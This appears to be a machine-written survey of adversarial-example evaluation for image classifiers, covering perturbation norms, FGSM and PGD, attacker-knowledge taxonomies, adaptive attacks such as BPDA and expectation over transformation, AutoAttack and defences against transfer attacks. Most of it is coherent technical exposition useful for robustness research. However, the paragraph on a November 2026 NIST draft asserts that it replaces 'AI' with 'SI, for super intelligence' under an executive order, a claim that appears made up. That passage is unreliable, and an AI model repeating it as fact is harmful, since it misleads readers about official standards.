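# Evaluating defences against adversarial examples: attacker knowledge, noise levels and relative change in accuracy

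## Adversarial examples, attacker knowledge and noise levels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) a developer sets by training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. A defence is a change to the model, its training or its handling of inputs that is meant to make such alterations less effective. To judge a defence, an evaluator alters a set of test pictures as an attacker would, runs the defended model on them and counts the correct answers.

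The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time, then classified the picture as a gibbon. The pattern changed the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record and is too small for a person to see. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example with both labels.

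### How big is an alteration?

An 8-bit colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Call the original image x, the altered one x′, and the difference δ = x′ − x, which is a list of n numbers. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

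The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so it grows with both the number of values changed and the size of each change. The noise level ε, sometimes called the "perturbation budget", is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the norm the evaluator has stated.

A common setting for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because attacks clip their results to the range an image can hold, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

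Two alterations can be almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm but very different sizes in the ℓ∞ norm. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels square, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, while turning only one black pixel white gives √3 ≈ 1.73. In ℓ∞, the faint overall change measures 0.031 and the white pixel measures 1, the maximum possible.

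An ε is hard to interpret without its norm and scale. The 0.007 in the panda example is one step of an 8-bit file, but on a scale from 0 to 1 one step is 0.0039. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, or about 64 steps out of 255. They justified this seemingly large value by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty.

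Some authors don't limit how much each picture can be altered. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) divide the ℓ2 length of each alteration by the ℓ2 length of the picture and average the ratio over the test set. This average gives the typical relative size of an alteration, so some pictures may have been altered more.

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, know of no norm or other mathematical distance that accurately tracks human eyesight. Norm limits also fit real attackers poorly, since someone trying to get a malicious program past a detector cares whether the program still works, not whether it looks similar. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend the norms, because a model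 that fails against norm-limited alterations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Withstanding norm-limited alterations, however, doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand realistic ones.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Let f be the classifier, and let the test set hold N pictures x₁ … x_N with correct labels y₁ … y_N. Write 𝟙[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

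$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The second formula takes the minimum over all permitted alterations, so the model loses the point for a picture if even one alteration fools it, however many others it withstands. Because δ = 0 is always permitted, a picture that the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows.

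For a large network, nobody can compute that minimum by brute force. With ε = 8/255, a mid-range colour value has 17 permitted settings, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search for one version that fools the model. Such a version may exist even if the attack doesn't find it, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues see this as the main difficulty, because a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate how a model behaves on average, but there is no similar shortcut for the worst case.

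Papers also measure an attack's effect in different ways. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and an attack then fools it on 500 of those 900. The model's measured robust accuracy is 40%, while the attack's success rate is 56% if the evaluator counts only the pictures the model originally got right. Guo and colleagues count any change in the model's prediction as a success, including a switch from one wrong label to another.

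### Two gradient attacks

Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives a poor answer for picture x with correct label y. The developer adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while an attacker leaves θ unchanged and adjusts the picture to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, shows whether a small increase in each of the picture's n values would raise or lower the loss.

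The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. FGSM was designed to be fast and needs only one gradient computation per image. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was never meant to find the smallest alteration that works.

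Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where α is a step smaller than ε and Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step, and can repeat the whole run from other starting points, keeping the worst result. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a colour value that began at 120 might start its run at 125, go to 127, overshoot to 129 and come back to 128. The repetition matters because the gradient at the original picture is only a local guide, and the best direction can change a short way off.

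Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was good for the networks they tried, but they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

*Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) reprints a row of results from Guo and colleagues that shows how much the choice of attack matters. A network trained on FGSM examples had a clean accuracy of 80.3%. Its accuracy against FGSM was 69.2%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look rather good. Its accuracy fell to 1.8% against DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary between classes.

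### Adversarial noise and random noise

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for what these attacks add, because it isn't random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value in a picture goes up or down by ε. Leaving clipping aside, the resulting change has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as an FGSM alteration with the same ε. The two differ only in which values go up and which go down, but that pattern accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect.

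A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. An alteration δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who knows the weights can set each δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of wᵢ, so that every term raises the score. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in this way. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output, and the total grows with the number of inputs.

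With coin tosses, the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and if all the weights have the same size m, the typical change is εm√n. Chosen noise therefore changes the score √n times as much as random noise of equal size. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet (a benchmark with 1,000 classes). For example, with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attacker changes the score by 0.96, while random noise typically changes it by 0.017. The factor is smaller when the weights differ in size.

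The square-root rule largely carries over to neural networks, even though they are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) proved bounds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too sharply. The bounds agree with earlier experiments, in which the same networks that failed under chosen noise coped fairly well with random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) summarises the earlier theory as a ratio that grows like √d in the ℓ2 norm, where d is the number of inputs.

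Training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with random noise and then attacked them with FGSM. The error rate was 86.2% when the training noise was randomly +ε or −ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly from −ε to +ε. A network trained without noise had an error rate of 89.4%, and one trained on FGSM examples had an error rate of 17.9%.

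Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who searches for the failure may find it straight away.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters, which many attackers would not have. These attackers can train a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target (a transfer attack). Or they can send images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. The following table lists the attackers that come up most often and what each one knows.

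| Attacker | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Outputs | The defence | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only how the defender draws it |
| Knows the training recipe, builds substitutes | yes | no | its distribution | not needed | yes | only how the defender draws it |
| Has the model, unaware of the defence | yes | yes | varies | of the undefended model | no | no |
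| Has a similar model, unaware of the defence | yes | no | varies | not needed | no | no |
| Can only send queries | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Architecture here means the number, type and order of the network's layers. Even an attacker with "full knowledge" does not know the secret key. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys private, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to do the same on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers drawn anew for every picture are acceptable, but a single fixed random vector added to the network's output is not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it and recover the vector.

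An attacker may know every detail of a defence without using that knowledge, for example by running PGD with its default settings. An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation that doesn't attempt one as fundamentally flawed.

### One attacker, several names

Most papers use the labels "white-box", "grey-box" or "black-box" without spelling out these columns, and the meanings of the labels vary from one paper to the next.

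Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the network's parameters but doesn't know about the defence. They add that Guo and colleagues had called the same setting "white-box". The January 2018 version of Guo and colleagues' paper uses "gray-box", so the label may have changed between versions. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge", a term they take from earlier work. An attacker who knows the parameters but not the defence can therefore appear in the literature as white-box, grey-box or zero-knowledge, and "defence-unaware" is clearer than any of these terms.

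"Black-box" is also used inconsistently, sometimes within a single paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first define the black-box attacker as someone who knows nothing about the network or the defence. In their experiment, however, they assume that the attacker knows the architecture, and they compute the attack on a separate network of the same design. Ge and colleagues report three uses of the term: an attacker who can only send queries, one who trains substitute models, and one who isn't targeting the defence. They keep "black-box" for the query-only attacker and coin "translucent-box" for someone who knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the final parameters. They reasonably object to calling this attacker black-box, given how much the attacker knows.

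*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and counts adaptive attacks as white-box. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

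Even careful definitions disagree on that last case, an attacker who has all the parameters but no training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this attacker grey-box, while Ge and colleagues say white-box, because knowing the training data doesn't help an attacker fool a finished model they already hold. Ge and colleagues seem right on that point, since the gradient formulas use θ and the picture under attack but not the training data.

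NIST published a draft successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026. Hamin and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge is still listed separately from capabilities, as in the 2025 edition. That edition lists the ability to query a model under capabilities, so the "outputs" column in the table above would partly belong under a different heading from the rest. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which act on their own and do not just return a label, and comments are open until 18 December 2026, according to NIST (2026). The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". An executive order told federal agencies to make the switch, as reported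 in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Three choices behind every figure

An evaluator has to decide which attacker to assume, which noise levels to test, and whether to summarise the results as, for example, accuracy at one noise level, an average over several, or the relative change from clean accuracy. Headline figures often omit these decisions. For example, Guo and colleagues report that their best defences eliminate 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Their grey-box attacker has the model but doesn't know that a defence exists, and the noise level is an average change of 8% in pixel values. The percentages are the share of attacks that the defence undoes, not its accuracy. One of their simpler defences, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each picture, had an accuracy of 40–60% on attacked pictures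 in the grey-box setting, compared with 76% for the undefended network on unaltered pictures.

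## The case for assuming an attacker who knows everything

Between 2018 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr, Jonathan Uesato and their co-authors re-tested dozens of published defences and found most of them much weaker than their designers had reported. They concluded that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the full details of the defence. Their main argument follows from the formula for robust accuracy.

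### Any attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is a minimum over all permitted alterations, so accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on it. Running more attacks can only tighten the bound, provided the evaluator counts a picture as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. Suppose a model gets 100 pictures right, and one attack then fools it on 30 of them and another on 25, with 10 in common. Its accuracy on these pictures is 70% under the first attack and 75% under the second, but it withstands both on only 55. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this per-picture count in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

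An attacker with more information can always ignore the extra, so the best attack available to a fully informed attacker is at least as strong as the best one available to anyone else. A partial-knowledge test therefore gives a looser bound on the defence's robustness. This ordering holds only for the best attack of each kind, and a badly run full-knowledge attack can easily do worse than a good attack with less information. Carlini and colleagues treat that outcome as a warning sign. If an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, the defence is probably masking its gradients, which means making them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

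Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between true and measured robustness "obscurity" in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Testing on more pictures doesn't close this gap, and for transfer attacks even unlimited computing may not, because a perfect attack on the substitute model can fail against the real target. On this view, the useful question is whether the test would have found adversarial examples if there were any.

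For a few networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%. The network came with a proof that its robust accuracy on the test set was at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between those two values. Its designers had measured 96.38% with their own attack. Most such proofs require a network designed to make them possible. For other networks, an evaluator has only the upper bound and can tighten it only by using stronger attacks.

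### Attackers who know about the defence

Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can't see the parameters.

Often nobody tries to keep a defence secret. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises an earlier study for testing a defence only against attackers who didn't account for it. The defence was meant for image compression, where standards are public. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the most common assumption in robustness research is now that attackers have full knowledge, partly because researchers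 now publish the code and models for new defences.

Athalye and Carlini examined two defences in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). One was a denoiser, a neural network that cleans up each picture before it reaches the classifier. Its designers described their tests as white-box, but had computed the attacks on the undefended classifier and acknowledged that "oblivious" was the better word. When Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

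They argue that security against defence-unaware attackers "is not useful", because many earlier defences already provide it. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and look for a way round it. Carlini also had a more personal reason to object, because he and David Wagner had defined the defence-unaware attacker in an earlier paper. They wanted to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak opponent, but other researchers cited the paper to justify testing nothing stronger. Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making their purpose explicit, and they discourage anyone from citing the paper that way.

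An attacker can exploit knowledge of a defence without access to any parameters. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines an earlier defence that distorts a model's output scores to mislead attackers who rely on them. The adaptive version of the attack pushes the score down as usual, but pushes it up for a while when progress stalls. This cut accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's work on its Gemini models, likewise assumes that real attackers who know about a deployed defence will optimise against it.

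### How an adaptive evaluation proceeds

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of these defences had been published with adaptive evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers tended to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what would break the new one.

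In their own procedure, the evaluator first reads the paper and the source code, looking for reasons the reported attacks might have failed, and then builds the simplest attack that could exploit those reasons. The attack should stay close to plain gradient ascent on a suitable loss, because simple attacks are easier to debug. The details depend on the defence, but several problems come up repeatedly.

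Some defences process the picture before classifying it. If t is the cleaning step and f the classifier, a defence-unaware attacker designs a pattern against f(x), and t then removes much of it. An adaptive attacker works on f(t(x)), the system that gives the answer. When t is itself a neural network, as with the denoiser above, the adaptive attack needs no new technique, because the two networks form one longer network with an ordinary gradient.

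Some cleaning steps have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 108 and 109 both become 96, so the measured slope is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But raising the value from 108 to 116 changes the rounded result to 128. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner address this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real rounding step when computing the model's answer, but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. Because the rounded picture resembles the original, it often works to compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing.

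The attacker can also estimate a gradient from outputs alone. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which draws a list v of random +1s and −1s, shifts the whole picture a small distance c along v and then against it, and compares the losses:

$$g=\frac{L(x+cv)-L(x-cv)}{2c}\;v$$

Each estimate takes two runs of the model, regardless of the number of pixels, and the attacker averages over many random lists. The method is slow, but it can also be used to check gradient attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of pictures, which is decent evidence that this network wasn't masking its gradients.

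Attacks that estimate gradients can fail for the same reason as attacks that compute them. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on detecting phishing links. The output of such a model is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An attack called ZOO, which nudges one input at a time to measure the slope, left an average accuracy of 98% across the noise levels tested. Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use the slope, left 36%.

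Randomised defences need averaging. If the defence makes a random choice r for every picture, such as how much padding to add, the attacker samples several choices and follows the mean gradient, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing r at one value. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't what is protecting the model, and the attack is probably broken. Evaluators still often neglect this step. In *AUTO-ART*, a synthesis of nine sources on robustness testing, Talluri (2026) describes the case of diffusion purification, in which an image-generating network adds random noise to a picture and then removes it. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through this long process incorrectly and sampled too few random draws.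 With both errors fixed, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker then has to fool the classifier and stay below the detector's threshold at once, so the detector's suspicion score D goes into the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

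The constant λ sets how much weight evasion gets. Uesato and colleagues used this attack against a detector that had caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples, and it then caught none. Balancing two goals can make the search harder, so Tramèr and colleagues often prefer another method. They pick an unaltered picture from a different class and adjust x until the network's internal values match the ones that picture produces, which leaves many detectors with little sign that x has been altered. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks and fail once an attacker optimises against their scores.

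All of these attacks depend on their loss, which Tramèr and colleagues say should be "consistent", meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at a picture that the model still classifies correctly. They found this problem in several of the thirteen evaluations. Weak attacks can also cause harm in training. When designers combined a new defence with training on adversarial examples, the model was often less robust than with that training alone, because the attack used in training had missed too many adversarial examples.

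Finally, the evaluator checks that the search has run long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying at least ten random starting points. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. Other checks need no knowledge of the defence. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, and a larger noise level should never raise the model's accuracy. At an ℓ∞ noise level of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same flat grey, so accuracy above chance at that level means the attack is faulty.

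A smooth, settled attack curve doesn't prove that a network is robust, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The paper recorded the loss at each PGD step for two small networks trained on adversarial examples of clothing pictures. Their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, while their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar curves. The experiment is better evidence that an attack's behaviour at one noise level doesn't reliably predict accuracy at another.

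### AutoAttack as a minimum test

All this takes skill and time, and the person doing it is often the designer of the defence, who would rather the attack failed. Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could get the evaluation wrong, and they blamed the need to tune attacks for each defence. They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four.

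Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100). If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

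The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has an awkward dependence on scale. Say a model gives the correct class a score of 6 and two other classes 4 and 1. The standard conversion to probabilities gives the correct class 88%. Multiply all the scores by 100 and the model makes the same decisions, but the computed probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. A defence can therefore defeat this attack by accident, just by producing large scores. The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein devised, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores, z):

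$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the loss is −2/5 with or without the factor of 100. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and succeeds if that alteration fits within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores and may send up to 5,000 queries per picture.

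Using four different attacks helps when one of them fails badly. One of the CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's test deliberately scrambled the network's gradients. FAB left its accuracy at the clean figure of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Across the defences without random components, the cross-entropy attack was at worst 89 percentage points behind the best of the four, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. The attack with the new loss was always less than 12 points behind.

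AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of those 49 models, without any tuning, and it soon became the default. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Readers can also compare papers because everybody runs the same test. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, still uses AutoAttack as the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

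People sometimes trim AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, and it reports accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. This difference is small, and for any one model it could come from testing on only a quarter of the images.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues, writing at about the same time, insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. These positions are compatible, because failing AutoAttack is enough to show that a defence is not robust, but a defence that passes should still be attacked by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure,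 which allows for corrections from stronger attacks.

### What a fixed attack misses

Dummy-class defences show how badly the standard test can go wrong. With such a defence, a ten-class model has twenty outputs, one for each real class and one for its dummy partner. During training, the designer steers adversarial examples of cats towards "dummy cat". When the finished model outputs "dummy cat", the system converts the answer to "cat", which is correct.

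AutoAttack's losses reward pushing the true class's score below some other score. Suppose the altered picture gets 2 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 4 for dog. "Cat" has lost, so by the usual criterion the attack has succeeded, but the system still answers "cat". A real success needs a wrong class to beat both the true class and its dummy:

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i$$

where K is the number of real classes. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack around this condition. It lowers both scores together and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a leading dummy-class defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack's 4,900 steps and 32.01% under 100 steps of the new attack. A longer version with 1,000 steps brought it to 29.52%. For the other five combinations of defence and dataset that they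 tried, the longer attack came out between 10 and 26 points below AutoAttack.

This is the inconsistent loss that Tramèr and colleagues had warned about, and more computation wouldn't have fixed it. A defence can also end up fitted to a fixed test, whether or not anyone intends it. The remedy is for an evaluator to study how the defence works.

AutoAttack can also fall short on models with more ordinary designs than dummy classes. Talluri cites an attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models by handling cases where one part of the loss outweighs another, though that count doesn't show how large the differences were. Talluri also lists the reliability of fixed attack sets among five points on which the nine sources contradict each other.

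Plain PGD, which many papers still use on its own, also depends on someone choosing its settings well. Rajhans and Khawarev found that PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM to a small neural network, which should not happen. On the phishing data, average accuracy across noise levels was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under FGSM. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a value by at most 0.1 from its starting point, while FGSM moved every value by the full ε, which went up to 0.3. Their tests with other step sizes confirmed that this setting caused the result. Carlini and colleagues' check that a multi-step attack does more damage than a single-step one catches this mistake.

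The number of starting points matters less, at least for comparing models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ran ten-step PGD on 20 networks from one starting point and from five, and the two rankings of the networks had a correlation above 0.97. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the attack's success rates but didn't change which type of network was more vulnerable. Extra starting points don't fix an attack whose steps are too short or whose loss is wrong, because every run then fails in the same way.

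### Is such an attacker realistic?

Few real attackers have a model's parameters, but Carlini and colleagues argue that whether it is too cautious to assume they do depends on why someone is measuring robustness. They give three reasons for measuring it. The first is to stop real attackers. The second is to learn how a system might behave in the worst case when nobody is attacking it, such as when a self-driving car meets an unlucky combination of conditions. The third is to track how far machine perception remains from human perception, since people don't mistake a panda for a gibbon because of a faint pattern.

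For the last two purposes, the attacker is a means of measurement, so it doesn't matter whether such an attacker exists. Withholding information from the attacker would only make the measurement less sensitive. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as the best attack requires.

Where real security is the goal, they argue that a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, and that the result still holds if the code leaks or an employee leaves. They also see little reason to limit the attacker's effort, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. They accept, however, that testing a spam filter against outsiders who can't reach the model will look very different from testing a car's vision system, and they say that a defence justified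 on security grounds should model some realistic adversary.

A defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge might still stop most of the people who will ever attack it. Athalye and Carlini reply that, in their experience, defences that are insecure against full-knowledge attacks tend to be insecure against black-box attacks too. Uesato and colleagues otherwise share their outlook, but credit the field with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defence is in use. One of their two examples is the denoiser whose accuracy fell to 0% under full-knowledge attacks.

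## The case for testing attackers with partial knowledge

Most people who might attack a classifier don't have its parameters. If the model runs on a company's own servers, they can do little more than send it pictures and perhaps download similar models. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should concentrate on these attackers, because defending against one who knows everything lowers accuracy on clean images too much. The main defence that holds up under full knowledge is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples computed against itself. On ImageNet, the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a common network design) they could find had a clean accuracy of 63%, compared with 80% for an undefended one. Users bear that loss even when nobody attacks. An operator who won't accept it is left with the undefended network,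 which scored 0% in their tests against attacks computed on public models.

Operators can also protect a model without changing it, by keeping its parameters secret, returning only the predicted class, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious patterns. None of this stops someone who computes an adversarial example on a public model and submits it. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore propose using these protections against query-based attacks and model theft, and training the model to resist transfer attacks from public models.

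### A defence against attacks from public models

The attacker with partial knowledge has full access to every public model trained for the same task, but can't train or fine-tune a network, because suitable data isn't available or the work would cost more than the attack would earn. The attacker can submit altered pictures to the target but can't run an attack that needs many queries. The assumption about queries suits authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt may be enough to get caught.

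With s public models and a attack algorithms, such an attacker has only s × a attacks to choose from, so Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game with a finite list of moves. In the simple version, the defender trains a separate network against each attack, and both sides choose at random from their lists. With four public models and PGD as the only algorithm, the best strategies on both sides gave the defender an average accuracy of 73.0%. In the second version, the defender trains one network against all the attacks together, minimising

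$$L(f(x),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{s\cdot a}\pi_i\,L(f(x'_i),y)$$

where x′ᵢ is the picture as altered by attack i and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker uses it. There is no known efficient way to find the best strategies for this game. But simply giving the four attacks equal weight produced a network with at least 90.4% accuracy against each of them.

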